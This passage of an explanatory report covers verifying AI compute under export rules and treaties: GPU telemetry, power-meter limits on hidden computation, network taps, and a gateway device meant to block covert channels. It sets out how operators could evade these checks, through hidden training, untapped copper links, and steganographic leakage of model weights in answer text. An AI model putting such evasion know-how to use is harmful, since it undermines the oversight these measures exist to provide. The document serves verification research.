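As the law firms describe it, the rule relies on these customer checks, and the requirement to install Fleet Intelligence comes from NVIDIA. Customer checks and Fleet Intelligence address different problems. A GPU can stay in the same approved building while the operator rents it first to a permitted customer and then to a prohibited one, and a location check would give the same result both times. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, as WilmerHale's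 *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority. NVIDIA wants Congress to pass such a law.

#### Privacy, vendor power and foreign trust

The privacy concern arises because the agent collects readings similar to those Rahman and Tajdari used to recognise training. If the agent takes readings often enough, NVIDIA could probably infer how busy a cloud company is and how much of its business is training. Publishing the agent's code lets customers see what data leaves their servers, but it does not limit what NVIDIA can do with that data.

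The requirement also adds to NVIDIA's power over its customers. Tom's Hardware observes that official partners get preferred access to scarce chips, which gives NVIDIA leverage to make them enrol. NVIDIA also designs the chips, signs their firmware, sets the reference values and runs the service that checks chips against them. Intel offers a verifier that runs locally, but it still depends on NVIDIA to supply the reference values and confirm that certificates are valid. Users of either verifier therefore have to trust NVIDIA, which has a commercial interest in keeping its customers eligible to buy.

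*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin of the server company International Computer Concepts, who worries that the new export rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". He says honest customers in Malaysia who have already passed background checks now face more compliance requirements. But his company would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval.

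Foreign governments have a stronger reason for distrust, because an American company that works with American export authorities holds the keys and the data. A rival state could hardly accept that company's word in a treaty dispute. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the guarantee processor to be open source and all parties to be able to inspect it. Each device could accept an update only if a set number of the parties had signed it, so that no government could change the rules alone.

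### A power meter that the verifier owns

Every operation uses energy, and a meter on the power supply can measure that energy without using the operator's chips or software. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate how much hidden computation such a meter can rule out. They assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really took place, which the verifier has to confirm in some other way. The energy used over a given period is then:

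total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

Overhead is the energy that the chip uses regardless of its calculations. The verifier knows the total energy and the number of declared operations, but can only estimate a range for each of the other quantities, including overhead. If the declared work could have used a lot of energy, the verifier has to accept a high total as honest. But if that work actually used little, the operator could have run hidden work with the rest.

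#### Why energy per operation varies

A chip uses energy when its transistors switch, so the energy an operation uses depends on how many switch and at what voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham ran matrix multiplications on an NVIDIA A100 using 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location.

The number format had the largest effect on the energy per operation, which typically differed by a factor of 13.5 between the 32-bit and 8-bit formats because wider numbers need more circuitry. The values being multiplied changed it by a factor of 1.9, since multiplying zeros makes fewer transistors switch than multiplying varied numbers. Where the chip stored the data changed it by only 4%, though the effect would probably be larger for memory-heavy work. Overall, an operation used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

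Voltage also matters, and it usually rises with clock speed. The researchers could not control the clock on their machine, so they estimated from other studies that voltage adds a factor of about 1.5. Overhead varied too, with an idle card drawing from 63 watts when cold to 96 watts just after heavy work.

#### The measure β

β is the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter cannot exclude, as a share of what the machine could do at peak speed in the declared number format. It is the smaller of two limits:

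energy limit = (h × d + o) / e

capacity limit = (1 − h) × s

Here h is the share of capacity the declared work uses, d is the uncertainty in the energy per declared operation, and o is the uncertainty in overhead divided by the number of operations the machine could perform. The variable e is the least energy a hidden operation could need, and s is the peak speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared work's.

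Suppose the verifier has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. On the A100, d is then 1.09 picojoules, o is 0.13 and e is 0.51. Hidden work in an 8-bit format could run twice as fast, so s is 2. If the declared work uses 42% of capacity, the energy limit is (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) / 0.51, or about 1.16, and the capacity limit is 0.58 × 2, also 1.16. This is the worst case, because less declared work would lower the energy limit and more would leave less chip time for hidden work. β can exceed 1 because capacity is defined by 16-bit operations, which are slower than 8-bit ones.

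The figure of 1.16 may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that every quantity takes the value most favourable to a dishonest operator, and perhaps no real program can achieve all of these values at once. Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore ran pairs of programs that performed the same declared work and used the same total energy, but one program in each pair also did hidden work. The meter test could not distinguish between the two programs in a pair. The hidden work reached 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so the true worst case for this chip lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

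#### Stricter conditions

β falls as the verifier learns more or makes stronger assumptions. Each row of the table keeps the conditions above it.

| Added condition | β |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared 16-bit format | 1.16 |
| The verifier reruns it on its own hardware, knows the original clock speed and data location, and can predict the energy to within 0.05 picojoules per operation | 0.34 |
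| Hidden work needs at least as much energy per operation as two sections of a language model that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| The chip holds a loaded program throughout, so its overhead cannot fall to that of a cold card | 0.059 |

The condition on clock speed is currently the main obstacle. A chip could attest its clock speed, the operator could lock the speed under supervision, or an antenna near the rack might detect it, but no verifier can use any of these methods yet. Without one of them, rerunning the declared work leaves β at about 1.

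The assumption about hidden work accounts for most of the remaining improvement. The value of 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which is useless for training, while the language model sections needed at least 2.53 picojoules. But those sections are only two examples, and other useful work might need less energy. The more modest assumption that hidden training would have to use 16-bit numbers lowers the first figure in the table from 1.16 to 0.66 and the second from 0.34 to 0.23.

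All these results come from one GPU model that is several generations old. Three other A100s gave values within 2 to 3%, but newer chips could differ more. The researchers read the energy from the GPU's built-in counter instead of an external meter. Because each program repeated the same calculation many times, the sensor's blind spots probably had little effect on the averages. An external meter would also measure cooling and power supply losses, which would make the overhead harder to predict and β larger.

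### What a meter adds to a declaration

No formula exists yet for a whole facility, but the single-chip figures can be applied to a cluster for a rough sense of scale. At peak speed, 100,000 chips of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could perform 7.8×10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The constructed test's value of 0.41 would leave room for 3.2×10²⁶ hidden FLOP, more than three times California's threshold. Even 0.059 would leave room for 4.6×10²⁵, which is below California's threshold but more than four times the EU's. A power meter therefore cannot replace an operator's declaration or confirm that the declared work took place.

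The test is more useful for exposing declarations that are badly wrong. If a site uses more energy than its declared work could need, the operator has to explain the excess. The test is most sensitive when the operator declares that its chips are idle, because no declared work can account for extra energy use. With the A100's figures, β for an idle chip is 0.26, and it falls to about 0.05 if hidden work needs as much energy as the measured language model sections.

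A meter on the whole building also helps check that the telemetry is complete, because it measures the power drawn by any chips the operator has left out. At about 2 kW per chip, including supporting equipment, 5,000 undeclared chips would add roughly 10 MW to a site that uses 200 MW. The verifier could detect the increase only if it could predict the site's normal consumption to within 5%, which would require well-calibrated meters and a reliable account of the declared jobs.

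Signed readings and an independent meter can therefore strengthen each other. An operator who falsified the chip's readings would also have to make them match the metered power. A trusted reading of each chip's overhead would remove the largest remaining uncertainty in the power calculation. Under the strictest conditions, this would reduce β from 0.059 to 0.030, which for 100,000 chips over a year would limit hidden compute to about 9.5×10²⁵ FLOP, just under California's threshold.

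## Network taps controlled by an outside verifier

A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a link for inspection. Like a verifier's own power meter, it bypasses the operator's chips and software, but it records what the chips sent and received rather than only how much energy they used. If the verifier controls the taps and they cover every relevant link, the operator can't hide a transfer by editing a log. The designs are recent, and nearly all the figures for their cost and security are estimates.

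### From a copy of the light to a checked record

Optical fibre carries data as light. A passive splitter sends most of the light on to its destination and a small part, typically 5 or 10%, to the tap. It contains no electronics and adds no delay. The procedure that nacicankaya describes turns this copy into evidence:

1. The operator declares what the chips are doing, including the code, data and models.
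2. The splitter copies the signal, and the tap converts the light back into bits.
3. The tap notes the time and separates each packet's contents from its headers, which hold addresses and other delivery information.
4. The tap computes a hash of the contents.
5. The tap signs the hash and the timestamp and sends them to the verifier's log. The operator keeps the data itself.
6. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and demands the matching data.
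7. The operator enters the data into a protected facility, which recomputes the hash. If it matches, the facility reruns the declared work on the recorded inputs and compares the result with the recorded output.

A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, however much data it covers. Changing even one character changes the hash, and finding other data with the same hash is practically impossible, so the operator can't substitute different data later. The facility reports whether a record passed without showing the verifier the contents. The hash excludes headers because operators rarely keep them and they contain random values that nobody could reconstruct.

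In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token of a chatbot's answer. If the first answer has 120 tokens and the second has 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The operator has to keep an index of which answers each hash covers. When the verifier challenges the first hash, the operator supplies both prompts and both answers. The facility reruns the declared model, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. A match is strong evidence that the declared model wrote the answers, because a different model would almost certainly have produced different text.

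Covering more packets with each hash reduces storage but increases the work that must be rerun for a challenge. With one hash per packet, a site with 100,000 GPUs serving users at full capacity would produce about 200 petabytes (PB) of hashes a year. Hashing 100 packets at a time would reduce that to 2 PB. One hash per month would take almost no storage, but a single challenge would mean rerunning a month of work.

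The operator would also have to store up to 1,260 PB of answers a year. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a site. They consider the storage figures a pessimistic upper limit because they assume that every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of labels.

Hashes of very short texts would endanger users' privacy, because the verifier could guess the text and check whether its hash matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could try every plausible sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together.

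### Why neither side has to trust the other's processor

The processor that computes the hashes belongs to the verifier, so the operator has to consider that the processor might also send out secrets. A second splitter, on the link that carries the hashes to the verifier, gives the operator a copy of every bit that leaves. The operator can compute the same hashes from the original data and spot any difference.

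A malicious tap could still hide information in the timing of its messages or in the light itself. The operator therefore adds its own device to the link, which receives the hashes and resends them on a fixed schedule. This device might change the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of its output to the verifier's processor. Each side relies on its own processor and checks the output of the other's. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple optical components that have no software and that both can inspect.

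This arrangement avoids having to check chips for hidden circuits, a problem that may have no good solution. In a survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues, Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single technique can adequately assure a state that a highly capable rival has not hidden circuits in a chip.

Hardware for the capture step already exists. Germany's stock exchange uses dozens of comparable devices to record trading traffic with precise timestamps. The devices are built around field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the owner can configure after manufacture. A mid-range FPGA costs about $4,000 and could hash 400 Gb/s using less than a quarter of its circuits, according to nacicankaya. Unlike an outside verifier, a stock exchange doesn't have to convince a rival state that its taps are harmless, though it does face traders who want to hide what they are doing.

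### Three places for taps

| Placement | What it shows | What it misses | Estimated share of data centre cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge links | Prompts, answers, commands and files that enter or leave | Work whose results stay on site | About 0.01% or less |
| Storage network | Which models and datasets the chips load, and when they save checkpoints | Extra use of a declared model that is already loaded | 0.3–0.5%, or 0.6–0.75% in a more detailed calculation |
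| Optical links between chips | Gradients and other intermediate results | Traffic that stays on copper links or below the tapped level | 0.2–1.5% |

These are nacicankaya's design estimates, based largely on retail prices for parts and an inferred price of $12 million for a 256-GPU unit. They leave out the physical security needed to stop someone from running a cable around the taps.

Edge taps offer the most evidence for the money. In principle they could be enough on their own, because an operator who wants to use a cluster secretly has to get instructions in and results out. The estimate for a site with 200,000 GPUs is about 150 FPGAs and 300 transceivers (the modules that convert between light and electrical signals), at a total cost of $885,000. This allows for 100 times the traffic that the site's chatbot answers alone would produce. Epoch AI puts the cost of xAI's Colossus 1, a real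 site of this size, at about $9.3 billion. Even at ten times the estimate, the taps would cost only about 0.1% of that.

Edge taps cannot detect hidden work if the operator keeps the results on site. An operator who expected the agreement to collapse could secretly train a model and store it until then. If the operator used the model to answer customers in the meantime, the answers would fail the rerun, but an unused model would leave no trace at the edge.

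Storage taps would make this harder, because a long training run normally loads data and saves checkpoints. Storage traffic comes in bursts. DeepSeek's file system, for example, averages about 3 GB/s but peaks at about 40 GB/s. Several units can therefore share the tap's processors, which keeps the cost down, as long as the operator avoids using all the storage links at full speed at the same time.

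The parts that nacicankaya lists for one unit's storage taps add up to between $35,000 and $60,000, or 0.3 to 0.5% of the unit's price. The appendix gives a total of 0.6 to 0.75%, which roughly matches the cost if $40,000 of replacement transceivers is included, although the appendix describes these as an extra. The true cost probably depends on whether the storage network already has a suitable type of fibre.

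Taps between chips cost about 0.2% if they cover only the links between units, and more if they also cover links inside them. A tap at one level of the network copies only the traffic that crosses that level. Taps on the links between buildings, for example, would miss a training job that fits inside one building.

Supply could be a bigger obstacle than price. The design for links between chips needs one optical switch per 256-GPU unit. nacicankaya takes the world's stock in early 2026 to be the equivalent of 15 million H100s, which would require about 58,600 switches. Manufacturers made around 10,000 in 2023 and, according to one forecast, will make more than 50,000 in 2029. The proposal therefore starts with edge taps, adds storage taps within about a year, and extends coverage to the links between chips over several years.

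### Reading one link at a time

A 256-GPU unit of the kind that nacicankaya analyses can exchange 204.8 terabits per second with other units, counting both directions. Recording a full day of traffic at that rate would take about 2.2 exabytes of storage. Recording only a few fixed links would be affordable, but the operator could send hidden traffic over the others.

The proposal is to put a splitter on every link and read the links at random. All the splitters lead to an optical switch, which connects one of 256 tapped fibres at a time to the processor. The estimate assumes the tap captures 0.01% of the traffic, or about 20 Gb/s. Since one fibre carries 400 Gb/s, the tap would record only about 5% of the time. Each unit would cost about $25,000.

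Suppose the tap switches to a new fibre every second and records its traffic for 50 milliseconds. At full speed, each recording contains 2.5 GB, enough to hold more than a billion 16-bit numbers.

If the numbers are part of a gradient, they depend on the model's parameters at that step and on the examples in the batch, so they work as a fingerprint of both. The operator labels each transfer with the job, layer and training step. The facility can load the declared checkpoint, rerun the relevant part of that step and compare the numbers. A match is strong evidence that the chips were training the declared model on the declared data at that moment. Numbers that match nothing the operator declared are evidence of undeclared work.

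A recording from a chatbot can be just as informative. Language models store intermediate results for text they have already processed, and a slice of these results can identify work on tens of thousands of tokens. But a single match does not show what the other chips were doing or how much compute a run used, so the verifier still needs compute accounting.

The tap deters cheating even on links it isn't reading, because the operator can't predict which fibre it will choose next. A hidden job might send gradients over only one of the 256 fibres and use it a fifth of the time. The tap would choose that fibre about 340 times a day, and about 68 of those recordings would contain the job's gradients. If the facility can recognise undeclared traffic, it would almost certainly notice a run of several weeks. However, a single ten-second transfer over one fibre has only about a 4% chance of coinciding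 with a recording.

The cost estimate does not fully address how to store the recordings. A hash is useful only if the operator can later produce exactly the same data, and no operator could keep all the traffic between its chips. The tap could store the recordings themselves, or the operator could regenerate the data bit for bit, an option nacicankaya considers more speculative.

At 20 Gb/s, each unit would produce about 220 TB of recordings a day. At the hard drive price that Cankaya and colleagues use, storing 90 days of recordings would cost about €355,000 per unit, which is around 3% of the unit's price and far more than the tap itself costs. The verifier would have to check and delete recordings quickly, or keep fewer of them. Keeping one in a hundred would cut the storage cost to about 0.03% of the unit's price and still leave about 20 recordings of the hidden job's gradients each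 month.

### Links that are hard to tap

Passive splitters do not work on copper, which carries most of the traffic inside a rack. Copying that traffic requires either a tap that reads the electrical signal and retransmits it, or a copying function that the switch maker builds into its chips. Both options need help from hardware vendors, and nacicankaya expects at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start.

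This blind spot becomes more serious as more computing power fits on one copper network. A rack of 72 GPUs with a peak of half an exaFLOP/s would take about 19 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. NVIDIA plans a system that connects 576 GPUs this way. It would take about 72 days with GPUs of the same speed, and newer GPUs will be faster.

Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, present a similar difficulty on a larger scale. A pod can contain more than 9,000 of them, so an entire frontier training run could take place inside one pod and send nothing through a tap between pods. Inside a pod, copper links connect the chips in small groups, and optical fibre connects the groups. Even the fibre is hard to tap, because it carries light of the same wavelength in both directions and Google's optical switches already use up much of the signal strength. A verifier at such a site would have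 to rely on edge and storage taps unless someone developed a new type of tap.

Splitters also weaken the signal on the links they monitor. According to nacicankaya, diverting 10% of the light reduces the amount reaching the receiver by up to about 16%, and diverting 5% reduces it by up to about 11%, because some light is also lost in the splitter and its joints. Most single-mode links, the type used over longer distances, should tolerate this. But measurements of Meta's network show that some links already have very little signal to spare, so adding splitters to a whole site would probably cause more link failures, and even a brief failure can interrupt a training job.

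Sending a smaller share of the light to the tap is safer for the working link but gives the tap a weaker signal. At the signalling speed of current 400 Gb/s links, good detectors can probably read a signal with 10% of the light. Upcoming links signal twice as fast, so the tap would probably need an amplifier.

Shorter links often use multimode fibre, which works with cheaper lasers but has no suitable amplifier. Replacing the transceivers at one level of the network would cost about 1% of the data centre's price, while specifying the right type from the start would cost about 0.1%.

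Encryption is a bigger obstacle to taps inside the data centre than at its edge, because NVIDIA is moving towards encrypting the links between GPUs with keys that stay inside secure hardware. Even the operator could not decrypt a recording of that traffic later. The links between Google's, Amazon's and AMD's accelerators are unencrypted, according to nacicankaya. An agreement could require tapped NVIDIA links to be unencrypted too, but this would remove some protection against a malicious operator.

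### The Secure Gateway Device

Messages can still be hidden in outgoing traffic when all of its contents are recorded, for example in packet headers or timing. In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues published a design for a Secure Gateway Device that would close most of these channels at the network edge. Cankaya also writes as nacicankaya, so the design and the cost estimates do not come from independent sources.

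The device sits between the site's internal network and the point where the site decrypts incoming traffic. Unlike a passive tap, it changes the packets that pass through it, replacing every header value the sender was free to choose, and releases them on a fixed schedule. The delay is short compared with the time a chatbot takes to answer. nacicankaya estimates that a 256-GPU unit could earn about $100,000 a day, so a breakdown would be expensive and the device would need spare parts that take over automatically.

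The replacement values have to be random, because predictable ones would help outsiders hijack connections. But if either side chose them, it could use them to send messages. The two sides therefore use a coin-flip protocol. Each picks a random number and commits to it, for example by sending its hash. Then both reveal their numbers and combine them into one. Neither side can steer the result, because each committed before seeing the other's number. Both can check through their splitters that the device used the agreed values.

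The device can't remove messages hidden in the text of the answers. If a rerun reproduced every answer exactly, there would be no room for such messages. In practice, small numerical differences between runs can change a word here and there, so the facility has to accept slight deviations, and an operator could exploit this tolerance. Earlier experiments suggest that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens per second:

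200,000 × 2,000 tokens/s × 0.1 bits = 40 Mb/s

At that rate, 1 TB of model parameters could leave in less than three days. This is a worst case in which every GPU serves text at full speed and the operator controls all the answers.

nacicankaya's estimate for a strictly controlled edge is 100 bit/s, which is 400,000 times lower. It rests on the assumptions that reruns can explain nearly all outgoing data and that strict rules limit the rest, such as temperature readings. The estimate is an informed guess, made without data on the real mix of traffic at the edge of an AI data centre. nacicankaya calls that mix the most important unknown in deciding whether edge taps are enough. If the guess is right, about 1 MB a day could get out, which is enough for a report on a secret experiment but far too little to copy a large model.

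Exact reruns would remove most of the gap between the two figures. In April 2026, DeepSeek released software for one of its large models that gives identical results on every run, reportedly with little loss of speed. Other inference software can often do the same if the hardware, the program and the number of requests processed together do not change, so the operator would need to log all three.

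The device can't stop an operator from hiding instructions to the cluster in incoming traffic, because users can write whatever they like in their prompts. It is meant to keep the results from getting out, and it can do that only if the site has no other connection to the outside.

Nobody had tested the complete design on hardware when the paper appeared. A software simulation of the packet cleaning ran at about 39 Mb/s, far too slow for a data centre. Other researchers have built similar packet-cleaning devices that handle 100 Gb/s, but those require everyone to trust the device's owner.

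### Prototypes, objections and replies

At least two groups have built prototypes with physical taps, Ulyssean in 2025 and the hardware company Amodo Design in 2026, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Progress towards a full system has been slow. Amodo Design graded the progress of 17 pieces of engineering work that a system of taps and reruns would need. According to a summary by *Fides*, an open-source software project, 4 were active, 6 had not started and 7 were not on track. The work that had not started included new types of tap.

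Fides simulates a tap that hashes records and reveals a random sample on demand. In one test, a simulated device hid a training step among its inference records in each reporting period. The expected chance of catching the device was about 46% per period and more than 99.7% over ten. The records were synthetic, so the result supports the sampling mathematics but does not show how well a real tap would recognise training.

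*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, describes a broader verification plan that uses network taps as its main source of evidence and evaluates the data in isolated facilities. The plan is still open to revision, and the paper invites readers to point out mistakes.

One objection is that exact reruns require every part of the software, including hardware vendors' code, to behave identically each time, and any update could break this. If monitored clusters became slow and awkward to use, operators would have a reason to move serious work elsewhere. Supporters reply that much inference software already gives repeatable results, and critics have largely conceded this point. Training is harder to rerun because each step depends on the one before it, so the facility needs a recent checkpoint,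 which can be terabytes in size. A site that only serves finished models is therefore the practical place to start.

False alarms are a more serious problem. A failed rerun could result from cheating, a faulty memory chip or a mistake in the facility's own software. If innocent failures are common, a dishonest operator can hide cheating among them. Nobody has measured how often they happen at a working site, and without that rate a verifier can't know how many failures to tolerate. The usual reply is that tests before deployment would show how often honest sites fail, and that an agreement would set out steps for investigating each failure.

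Critics also ask whether the system would rule out training across several data centres, since huge amounts of data would have to cross each site's boundary. If the sites at both ends of a link are under inspection, the verifier can tap each end and check that the hashes of the data sent and received match. If the link carries too much data to hash completely, the verifier could sample it at random, as it would the links between chips. Neither check would help if one of the sites were outside the agreement.

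The protected facility handles the operator's models and customer conversations, so the operator has to worry about leaks if the verifier supplies the computers. A large model could not leak through a very slow connection, but a valuable training technique might fit into a few pages of text. The verifier, in turn, has to worry that computers supplied by the operator will give false results. The suggested solution is for each side to run the check on its own machines inside the sealed facility and compare the results before anything leaves.

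Cryptography might eventually make the facility unnecessary. With a zero-knowledge proof, an operator could show that a declared model produced a given answer, without revealing the model. In one informal test on very small models, producing the proof took more than a million times as long as the original computation. Random checks would reduce the total computation, because the operator would have to prove only a tiny fraction of its answers.

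A simpler alternative is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data, so that they can serve users but not train efficiently. This requires only traffic metadata, which exposes fewer secrets than hashing and rerunning the contents. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference. The main threat to this approach is training that exchanges updates rarely and in compressed form. Taps could still expose such a run, because even a small update would not match any declared work.
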